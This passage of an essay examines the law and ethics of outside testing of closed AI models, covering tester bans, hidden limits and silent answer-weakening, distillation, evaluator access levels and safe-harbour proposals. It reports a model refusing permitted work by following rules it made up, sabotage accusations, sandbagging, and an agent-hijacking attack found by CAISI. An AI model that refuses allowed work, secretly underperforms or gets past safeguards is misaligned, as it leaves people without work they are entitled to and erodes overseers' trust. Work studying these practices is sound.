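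Continuing after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking terms of use doesn't by itself violate the Act. But Facebook had also sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. The company switched to other addresses and carried on, and the court held that this access was unauthorised. An evaluator who opens a second account after losing her first could face the same argument. She would also break Anthropic's Usage Policy, which forbids using another account to get round a ban.

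The Department of Justice reduced the risk of prosecution in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also said that some breaches of terms, such as creating fake accounts on hiring sites, don't justify charges by themselves. However, the policy defines security research as work on security flaws, so testing a model for racial bias or skill at chemistry may not qualify. The department can change its policy, and companies that sue don't have to follow it.

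### The copyright exemption that researchers asked for

Section 1201 of US copyright law creates a separate risk because it forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even for someone who copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one already covers good-faith security research on software.

In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Academics and companies that organise security testing supported it, and some wanted it to cover other harmful output too. They argued that researchers might avoid this research because a court could treat a safeguard as a digital lock and a jailbreak as breaking it.

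The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Office took the concerns seriously but found too little evidence that Section 1201 was preventing the research. The obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, such as terms of service and the power to suspend accounts, and an exemption wouldn't require a company to restore an account.

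The decision doesn't make AI red teaming illegal, and the Office's reasoning suggests that much of it may not violate Section 1201. But researchers didn't get the certainty they wanted. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next set is due.

### Probing as evidence in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. As evidence, it included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from those articles. The newspaper had found these by querying the model, so its testing method became part of the dispute.

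OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It claimed that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. OpenAI made this accusation in a request to dismiss parts of the case, not in a computer-crime claim of its own.

The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying. The Times said it had prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its articles.

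Tens of thousands of attempts would be unremarkable in an evaluation. A passage that matches an article word for word is good evidence that the model memorised it, however many attempts it took. But examples found through so many attempts can't show how often ordinary users receive such passages, which matters if the newspaper claims that ChatGPT replaces a subscription.

In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. In January 2026 he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These logs can show how often ordinary use produces the newspaper's text, which outside probing can't establish. Neither ruling decided whether the newspaper's tests were hacking, and the court had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

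### When testers lose their access

In the clearest confirmed case of a provider cutting off someone who tested its model, Anthropic ended general access to Claude for OpenAI, a competitor, in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on programming, writing and safety. OpenAI said evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

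Evidence about independent testers depends more on their own accounts. In 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney produced pictures closely resembling scenes from films. They said Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account and published more. They suspected that the company was unhappy with the investigation, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this was why it banned him.

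Some testers have received warnings without losing access. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several users who had tried to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning reported emails telling them to stop trying to get round its safeguards and warning that they could lose access after further violations. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find security flaws in AI systems, said the warning interfered with his safety work.

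In one confirmed case from social media, Facebook announced in August 2021 that it had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to do so to comply with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency. The Commission publicly replied that its order didn't prevent research in the public interest.

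These few cases can't show how often AI companies suspend good-faith testers. Researchers who lose an account may not publicise it, and those who do can't always tell whether a person or an automatic system made the decision. Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour so that people who follow agreed rules don't risk suspension.

### When a government cuts off access

Even a tester who follows every rule can lose access because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced that a US export-control directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The government cited national security. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, reports that Anthropic then cut off every customer to make sure it complied, so American evaluators lost access too.

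Outside testing may have caused the ban. Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to researchers' claim that they had found a way past Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If Anthropic was right about the cause, a finding that could have led to a repair instead led to a ban that stopped all outside testing of the model.

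Two days later, 54 security executives, practitioners and vendors published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had equivalent abilities. They wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future.

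William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security and didn't sign the letter, thought the government's reaction suggested that the worries about jailbreaking were real. But he criticised the sudden ban for causing chaos at Anthropic and in any critical industries that used the models. The suspension appears to have ended by 6 August, when Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier.

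## Is it right to limit what can be learned about a model?

A provider can justify limiting how many answers a stranger collects from its model, as long as people who test in good faith can still find out what the model does and report it. It is much harder to justify changing answers in secret or forbidding people to publish accurate results.

A good reason to stop a distiller may be no reason to stop an evaluator, even when the same limit affects both.

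### The provider's investment

The commercial argument for limits goes like this:

1. Developing a strong model costs far more than training another model on its answers.
2. If rivals can copy the model cheaply and undercut its price, the company that developed it may not recover its costs.
3. Companies that expect this will invest less in new models, and the public will lose the benefits.
4. So a provider may stop rivals from collecting its model's answers for training.

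Economists call such a rival a free rider, someone who enjoys a benefit without helping to pay for it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports this argument and the objection that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their models on pirated books and scraped articles. Either it is unfair to train on work without its maker's consent, in which case the providers did it first, or it is fair, and it's hard to see what is wrong with training on answers that the customer paid for.

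A provider can reply that a model trained on a novel doesn't replace the novel, whereas a copied model competes directly with the original. This argument is more convincing for novels than for news, because someone who gets an article's content from a chatbot has less reason to subscribe. But even if the provider is being hypocritical, its complaint about copying can still be sound.

It's also uncertain how much copying discourages investment. Tom's Hardware puts American spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, so distillation hasn't stopped investment, though nobody knows how much companies would have spent without it. Patent law protects inventors from free riders only if they publish how their inventions work, while a provider that keeps its model's design secret wants similar protection without publishing it.

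Even at its strongest, the argument applies only to copying a model. The invoice firm learns only a percentage, which no one could use to train a model.

### Preventing harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because learning that something is possible can help a capable person achieve it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out the most promising ones saves an attacker a lot of effort.

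Probing can create all of these. A model's answer might contain a working recipe for a poison, which would be a data hazard. A report that a model can find serious software flaws might give a criminal the idea of using one to find them. A table ranking models by their knowledge of toxins would show someone who wanted to make a poison which model to use, even if every score was already public.

The argument for limits is that some of what people learn by querying a model would help them do serious harm, that limits keep some of it from them, and that preventing serious harm is worth some inconvenience to everyone else. Anthropic adds that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without those safeguards. This is plausible, because the classifiers that check queries stay on the provider's servers, and training data made up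 of mathematics and programming answers contains few refusals.

But the company that makes the copy decides whether to add its own safeguards, just as a developer who trains a model from scratch must. And a model that learns algebra from Claude does not learn from it how to make a weapon. The harm argument therefore supports filters on dangerous subjects much better than a general cap on queries. Anthropic could reply that harmless and dangerous skills overlap, since better programming also helps someone write malware, and that nobody can recall a copy once its weights are public. Both points are true, but they apply to every strong open-weight model, however its developer trained it.

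Bostrom's list also includes hazards that threaten only one party. A company faces a competitiveness hazard, for example, when a rival might grow stronger by learning something. Information that could harm the provider may therefore pose no danger to the public, and a provider that cites safety may mainly be protecting its market. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as writing that Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

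Bostrom doesn't weigh these hazards against the benefits of information. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that a secret is worth having. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, helped make it a bestseller. A provider that blocks nearly every question about biology may likewise reveal that its model is good at biology.

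### What users agreed to

People should normally keep agreements they enter freely, and customers agree to the provider's terms when they open an account. On this view, an evaluator who breaks a limit wrongs the provider, however useful her results are.

But she may have had little choice, since leading providers commonly forbid research into their models' weaknesses. A provider can fairly tell someone who just needs a model to use an open-weight one if they dislike its terms, but that isn't a fair answer to someone who wants to know whether the provider's own model is safe.

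Customers also can't agree to something they don't know about. Anthropic disclosed Fable's hidden limits on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* and Goldman. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. If a technology site made this mistake, an ordinary customer could easily have missed the passage too.

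And an agreement between a hospital and a provider doesn't commit the patients, who may never have heard of the provider.

### What outsiders have a claim to know

If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, those patients have a strong claim to know whether it makes more mistakes about people like them. Outsiders can check a closed model only by querying it, so the provider should let them send enough queries to find out.

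People rely on medicines without running their own trials because a regulator can demand the maker's data and keep a bad drug off the market. If a public body had the same powers over AI models, a provider could reasonably give outsiders less access. Without such a body, independent testing is the nearest substitute.

Buyers have a simpler claim, which is that a seller owes them the model he described, and they can check that only by using it. They can't sensibly decide whether to keep paying if the provider has weakened some of the answers without telling them. Engadget reports that researchers worried they had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected. This argument supports allowing buyers a modest number of queries and strictly requiring providers to supply the model they advertised. It wouldn't usually justify the 30,000 queries needed to rule out a rare failure, though a hospital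 might have good reason to send them.

Scientists need others to be able to repeat their tests, which requires enough queries, a model that stays the same, and freedom to publish. Providers can reply that scientists have no general right to use other people's products, and that a saved copy of an open-weight model doesn't change. However, a study of an open model doesn't establish what Claude or ChatGPT can do. Providers also publish scores for their own models to attract customers, and a company that advertises a score should let others check it.

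### Who should choose the examiner?

A provider shouldn't decide alone who gets a higher rate limit or permission to attack the safeguards. By making those decisions, it chooses its own evaluators, and it has a large stake in what they find because a bad result can drive away customers. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that only a fairly small group of researchers, selected by the companies, had legal authorisation to evaluate the risks of deployed models.

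Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires many companies to have an audit and sets duties for auditors, so the comparison doesn't show that letting providers choose their evaluators is harmless. A provider's choice can also give the public too favorable a view of a model even if every evaluator is honest, for example if ten groups apply and the provider admits the five it expects to be gentlest.

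Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that developers can keep control of a model and still allow a good deal of scrutiny. Under structured access, people can use a model but never receive the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer's use controls govern who may use the model and for what, while its modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around those rules by changing or copying the model. Query quotas are one of his examples of a reproduction control. He compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

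Shevlane prefers structured access to publishing part of a system, because a partial release often gives people either too little to use the system or enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole system. With structured access, a researcher could send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return only the results.

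Shevlane acknowledges that structured access may concentrate power in the hands of developers, and gives two replies. First, unrestricted access lets each person use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. A collective say requires institutions, which are easier to build around a controlled model than around one that anyone can download. Second, wide availability often helps people who are already powerful. For example, an employee can't just start using AI surveillance software on the boss.

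These are good replies to the idea that open release would spread power evenly. They don't show that a company should hold the power until the institutions exist, and Shevlane doesn't claim they do. He suggests governments could set the standards for access and require developers to admit some outside researchers.

### Limits bind the people who obey them

Distillers and attackers can get around limits that honest evaluators obey, so a limit may hide more from evaluators than from attackers. Longpre and colleagues make this argument about suspensions and rate limits, which discourage well-meaning people from investigating the weaknesses that malicious people exploit.

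Burglars also ignore the law, and nobody concludes that locks are useless. Even a limit that some people evade stops the lazy ones and makes evasion more expensive for the rest. A simple calculation shows when the limit nevertheless does more harm than good. Suppose attackers find a share A of a model's flaws, evaluators find a share D, and the provider repairs a share f of those that evaluators find. If the groups search independently and the repairs come in time, the share of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

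A(1 − fD)

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and attackers find 40% of them while evaluators independently find 60%. If the provider repairs everything the evaluators find, attackers have 16 usable flaws. The provider then introduces a limit. Attackers get round most of it and still find 30%, but evaluators now find only 30% too. Attackers then have 21 usable flaws, so the limit has helped them even though they find fewer. If the provider had exempted evaluators from the limit, attackers would have only 12.

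If the provider can't repair the flaws (f = 0), the limit instead reduces the number of usable flaws from 40 to 30, whatever evaluators find. With these invented numbers, the limit does net harm only if the provider repairs more than two-thirds of the flaws that evaluators report.

### Does the rule against secrecy apply to models?

A long-standing maxim in computer security is that a system's safety shouldn't depend on keeping its design or flaws secret. Supporters of the maxim dismiss such reliance as "security through obscurity". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why openness often works for software. Attackers would probably find a flaw even if it were kept secret, programmers can often fix it completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users.

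Vulnerabilities can be harder to fix outside computer security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locking system by hand in every affected building. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

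Their paper is about publishing research and models, which differs from testing a model that runs only on its maker's servers. The provider of such a model can change it or its filters for every customer at once, which favours openness. But a language model is harder to repair than ordinary software, because there is no single faulty line of code that makes a particular trick work. The provider may block one wording and leave many others working. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, recovered memorised text that ChatGPT's training had only hidden.

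So the maxim applies to some findings better than to others. An ordinary test score is of little use to an attacker, so there is rarely a reason to keep it secret. If the provider can block a trick for getting past a safeguard, the evaluator can report it privately and publish it later, as Nasr and colleagues did. If the evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the provider can't reliably contain, publishing the exact prompts may help attackers more than anyone else. She can still say publicly that the ability exists, which governments and potential victims need to know to prepare.

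Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps people who can use a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Many people fall between a skilled state hacking group, which may not need an evaluator's prompts, and a complete novice, who may be unable to use them. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

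The maxim counts more clearly against hidden safeguards. Anthropic hid Fable's limits on AI research partly to stop users from probing them, so some of the limits' strength came from secrecy.

### Is a silent change to an answer deception?

One person deceives another by intentionally giving them a false belief, with or without a false statement. A bar owner who refills an expensive gin bottle with cheap gin deceives his customers even if he says nothing about it.

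Anthropic's original plan to secretly weaken some of Fable's answers fits this description. A user who received a weakened answer would naturally assume it was the best Fable could do. Anthropic was relying on that belief, because a user who knew an answer was weakened could reword the question or try another model.

In Anthropic's defence, it had announced the practice publicly. Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, and few feel deceived. Patients in a drug trial don't know who is taking the placebo, but they gave informed consent, whereas most of Fable's customers had probably never opened the system card.

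*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a different justification from the card. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms, and enforcing the rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A distiller who signed up under a false name has little reason to complain that the provider misled him in return. However, the safeguards responded to the subject of a request, such as building the systems used to train large models, and researchers who have deceived nobody also ask about these subjects.

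Hiding a model's reasoning or openly refusing to answer isn't deceptive in this sense, because the user can see that something is missing. Diao and colleagues' method, which can return the same answer to different accounts, is harder to classify. Every answer is one the model could have given anyway, so the method misleads only a customer who pools several accounts and assumes that their answers are independent.

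Secret changes also make honest explanations harder to believe later. In November 2026, users complained that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished, and some accused Anthropic of training it to sabotage their work. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's denial, says that company spokesman Edwin Arbus blamed excessive caution. He said that during long tasks, the model sometimes follows rules it made up so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic's own tests support the idea that something had gone wrong, since Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty.

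Arbus again called June's hidden limits a mistake. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected less than 0.1% of organisations, but once customers know that a provider has secretly weakened some answers, they have reason to suspect hidden limits whenever the model does badly.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

A provider has to examine everyone's queries to find coordinated accounts, because it doesn't know in advance which accounts belong together. With Fable 5, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of this data retention.

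No person will ever read most customers' conversations, but investigators do read some. Anthropic's inquiry into the Chinese laboratories found working passwords for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. One user, who Anthropic believed was probably connected with the Chinese army, had asked Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. These users did not know their requests were going to Anthropic.

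The laboratories that secretly forwarded the requests are mainly to blame for that. Many people will be glad that Anthropic saw the question about the cameras. But an investigator using the same methods would also see somebody's questions about a divorce or an illness. Stored conversations can also end up in court, as they did in the New York Times case.

Banks watch everyone's payments for signs of money laundering, and most customers put up with it. This partly supports monitoring by AI providers, but laws tell banks what to look for, and a conversation usually reveals much more than a payment. Shevlane thinks that providers can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy, but he leaves open how to do so. Monitoring seems easier to justify when software does most of the reading and the provider deletes ordinary conversations quickly.

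### Who is left out

Access that depends on nationality or affiliation excludes people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China shuts out researchers there, and the US directive of June 2026 barring access by foreign nationals also covered a French researcher at an American university. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

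Such rules have some justification, because a government may be able to force its citizens to hand over what they learn, and a provider can't easily investigate every applicant. But nationality is a poor guide to intentions, and location is easy to fake, as with the accounts in Moonshot's relay. So the rule stops a Chinese academic who fills in the form honestly, but a well-funded laboratory may get around it.

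Excluding people by country also removes some of the most useful testers. Longpre and colleagues note that independent researchers found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training text. People who speak those languages are best placed to find such problems, and many of them live in countries that a provider or a government might exclude.

Affiliation is easier to defend because a university or company can discipline its staff, which gives the provider someone to hold responsible. But it favours people who belong to a respected institution. If the institution must also be a partner of the provider, its researchers may hesitate to publish anything that would endanger the partnership.

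### Four limits under one test

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. Private companies don't normally have to pass it, but its four questions suit this problem:

1. Does the limit serve a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Is there a less restrictive way to achieve it about as well?
4. Is the benefit worth the remaining cost?

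A limit has to do well on every question. The table applies the test to four cases.

| Limit | Legitimate aim | Effectiveness | Least restriction | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 requests a minute | Yes, sharing capacity | High for capacity, low against copying | Yes, if evaluators can ask for more | Acceptable |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, protecting costly skills | Partial | Only if some evaluators can see more | Acceptable for most users |
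| Silent fallback | Yes, preventing harm or copying | Probably some | No, the provider can tell the user | Not acceptable as a general practice |
| Ban on publishing results | Rarely | None against copying | No | Not acceptable |

The per-minute cap is justified because it benefits other customers and still leaves room for a large evaluation. It would be ineffective as a defence against copying, since distillers use many accounts. A strict daily cap would be much harder to justify, because it could delay an evaluator by months.

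OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning by manipulating conversations with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. So hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it.

Limiting what can be learned about a model may work better with other defences. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut distillers' data harvest by 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources in the same report say the laboratories then turned to OpenAI's models, which they considered less well protected. Nobody has published records that would confirm either claim. If both are true, the safeguards protected Anthropic well but did less to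 stop distillation across the industry.

Hiding a model's reasoning mostly hurts evaluators who want to know how the model reached an answer. Ordinary customers lose less, since the final answers stay the same. A provider could reduce the harm by showing the reasoning to a few evaluators it has vetted. If it refuses to show the reasoning to anyone outside the company, the case for hiding it becomes much weaker.

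Silent fallback is unjustified mainly because a less restrictive measure exists, which is visible fallback. Anthropic already used visible fallback for other subjects, and within days it extended it to AI research. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. This is a real drawback, but a customer who sees a false alarm can object to it, and an evaluator can leave the question out of her score. Silent fallback may be reasonable in narrow cases, when a provider has strong evidence against particular accounts and needs a short time to trace the people behind them.

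A ban on publishing results doesn't stop distillers, because they don't intend to publish. Protecting a provider's reputation from accurate criticism isn't a legitimate aim. A provider may reasonably worry about incompetent tests, but it can answer them by publishing its own data. If a report contains a dangerous method, delaying publication or removing a few details deals with the danger and keeps the rest public.

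### Where people still disagree

People can accept this test and still disagree about limits. Someone who believes a model could soon help a small group kill thousands of people will accept heavy limits even if there is little evidence that they work. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate such dangers will want much better evidence. They may also disagree about who should control access. Shevlane would give governments a larger role, but the US government's directive in June excluded far more evaluators than any of Anthropic's rules had.

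People also disagree about which aims are legitimate, and making a refusal visible doesn't settle that. Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to tell users when it limits help with AI research, but thought dropping those refusals altogether would be much better. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the original policy "anti-science". Anthropic justified the restriction by arguing that recent models can speed up their own development, so unrestricted help might advance AI faster than people can make it safe. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research, so the technology would keep advancing and the restriction would only widen the gap between Anthropic and everyone else.

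## How can evaluators be let through?

Providers already let some evaluators past their usual limits, but they choose most of them themselves and give only a few extensive access. Since October 2026, six METR employees have been able to use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as its own risk staff. By contrast, a university group with an ordinary account can lose it on suspicion alone.

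Arrangements for evaluators range from promising not to punish outside testers to letting testers work inside the company. They differ in who decides which testers qualify, what those testers can see and whether they can publish what they find.

### A promise not to punish testers

In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research, in which a provider promises not to sue or suspend people who test its model in good faith and follow stated rules. They had reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Several developers protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's files, but few protected research on the model's behaviour, such as whether it gives racist answers.

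Under the proposal, providers make a legal promise and a technical one. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who follow the provider's rules on reporting flaws and protecting users' privacy. Under some existing policies, the company alone judges whether a researcher acted in good faith, so the promise is worth little to anyone who has embarrassed the company. The technical promise is not to close researchers' accounts because of their research. The provider could let universities or other outside bodies approve researchers in advance, or it could give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals.

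Longpre says in a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that less established researchers fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies they criticise. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

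Distillers and attackers may call themselves researchers. The legal half deals with this fairly well, because a court judges people afterwards and can look at what they did with the answers. The technical half is riskier, because if the provider leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, a distiller can finish collecting answers. Approving researchers in advance reduces this risk but also shuts out people no university will vouch for.

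In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which draws more on how software companies handle security flaws. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central body that passes each report to every company it affects. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a report to one provider may leave the other providers' models exposed.

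Companies have been slow to adopt these ideas. In February 2025 Stanford HAI found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The largest step since then came from HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat such research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised research.

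The word "authorised" matters under both American computer-crime law and Anthropic's rule against jailbreaking. But the framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a bank that builds a chatbot on Claude could presumably authorise tests of the chatbot but not of Claude itself. HackerOne's announcement also doesn't mention rate limits or account suspensions, so it mostly deals with the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

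It's also unclear who has adopted the framework. Participating companies can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, but the announcement names none of them. It names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic adopted the framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through an application process and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing and expects them to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. That limit suits software bug reports, but an evaluator measuring how often a model gives dangerous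 advice may need thousands of queries after the first bad answer.

### Extra access for security professionals

Under vetted access, a provider checks a user's identity and then relaxes some of its limits. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, whose monitors send suspicious security work to an older model. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI still forbids approved users to steal data, write malware or attack systems without permission. Teams that need a more permissive model can apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

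Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves professionals who do vulnerability research, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and similar work.

Both programmes mainly serve people who use a model to test other systems. An evaluator of the model itself can benefit too, because fewer refusals and fallbacks let her measure more of the model she asked for. But her score then reflects what a verified professional gets, so she should report it separately from the ordinary product's score. Security access also doesn't help someone studying a model's knowledge of biology.

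An identity check reveals little about how someone will use the answers. The provider can withdraw access whenever it likes, and ordinary rules on publication still apply.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

Government institutes and a few private evaluators negotiate their access directly with providers, often before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into three levels. Even the lowest, AL1, gives an evaluator much more access than a paying customer gets.

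| Level | What the evaluator gets | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, the model's full reasoning, versions without refusals or filters, the standing instructions | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus token probabilities, control over sampling, retraining on her own data, a detailed account of the company's tests | How common a behaviour is, with less uncertainty, and a better estimate of the most the model can do |
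| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations and gradients, full internal reports and transcripts | Whether the model has abilities that its answers don't reveal, and whether the company's own claims hold up |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. An ordinary customer gets a refusal and learns almost nothing about the ability. At AL1 the evaluator can query a version that doesn't refuse. If that version answers badly, she still can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or she asked in the wrong way. At AL2 she can train it briefly on chemistry examples and see whether its answers improve. At AL3 she can look at its internal activations for signs that it is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. She still can't prove the ability is absent, but she has ruled out more ways she might have missed it.

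AL2 also lets evaluators use fewer queries because it includes token probabilities. Providers have a reason to share these with few people, since they can expose the model's width. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. They suggest keeping the model on the provider's servers, logging what evaluators do and giving them accounts that expire. With such precautions, they think leading companies could provide AL2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full AL3 access on a closed model.

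A short testing period also limits what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 500 queries a day, a tester could collect 3,500 answers in a week, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,200. In four weeks she could collect 14,000 and rule out rates above about 1 in 4,700. She would also have time to write new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong, though the company may change the model in the meantime.

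CAISI, the US government's counterpart to the UK institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more work, its team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it understand how the system worked.

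### What the EU code asks for

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, providers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the model's standing instructions, training data and past test results.

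For monitoring after release, signatories have to give outside evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. This would remove two of the main obstacles to testing Fable 5 from outside: its hidden reasoning and its fallback.

The code doesn't define "appropriate" access to the model itself. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock's team matches to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is the team's own interpretation, and a provider could read the code less generously. The team based the levels on companies' public disclosures, so it may also have misjudged what counts as normal practice.

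### When a government stands in the way

An institute can lose access even when the provider is willing to grant it. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the institute had not received it. This was the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

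Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior US official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so a US review doesn't have to exclude the institute.

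Anthropic launched one of the new models, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. On the same day METR, an American non-profit, published a summary of its pre-launch test of the model. METR had therefore tested the model while the British government's institute was apparently waiting for permission.

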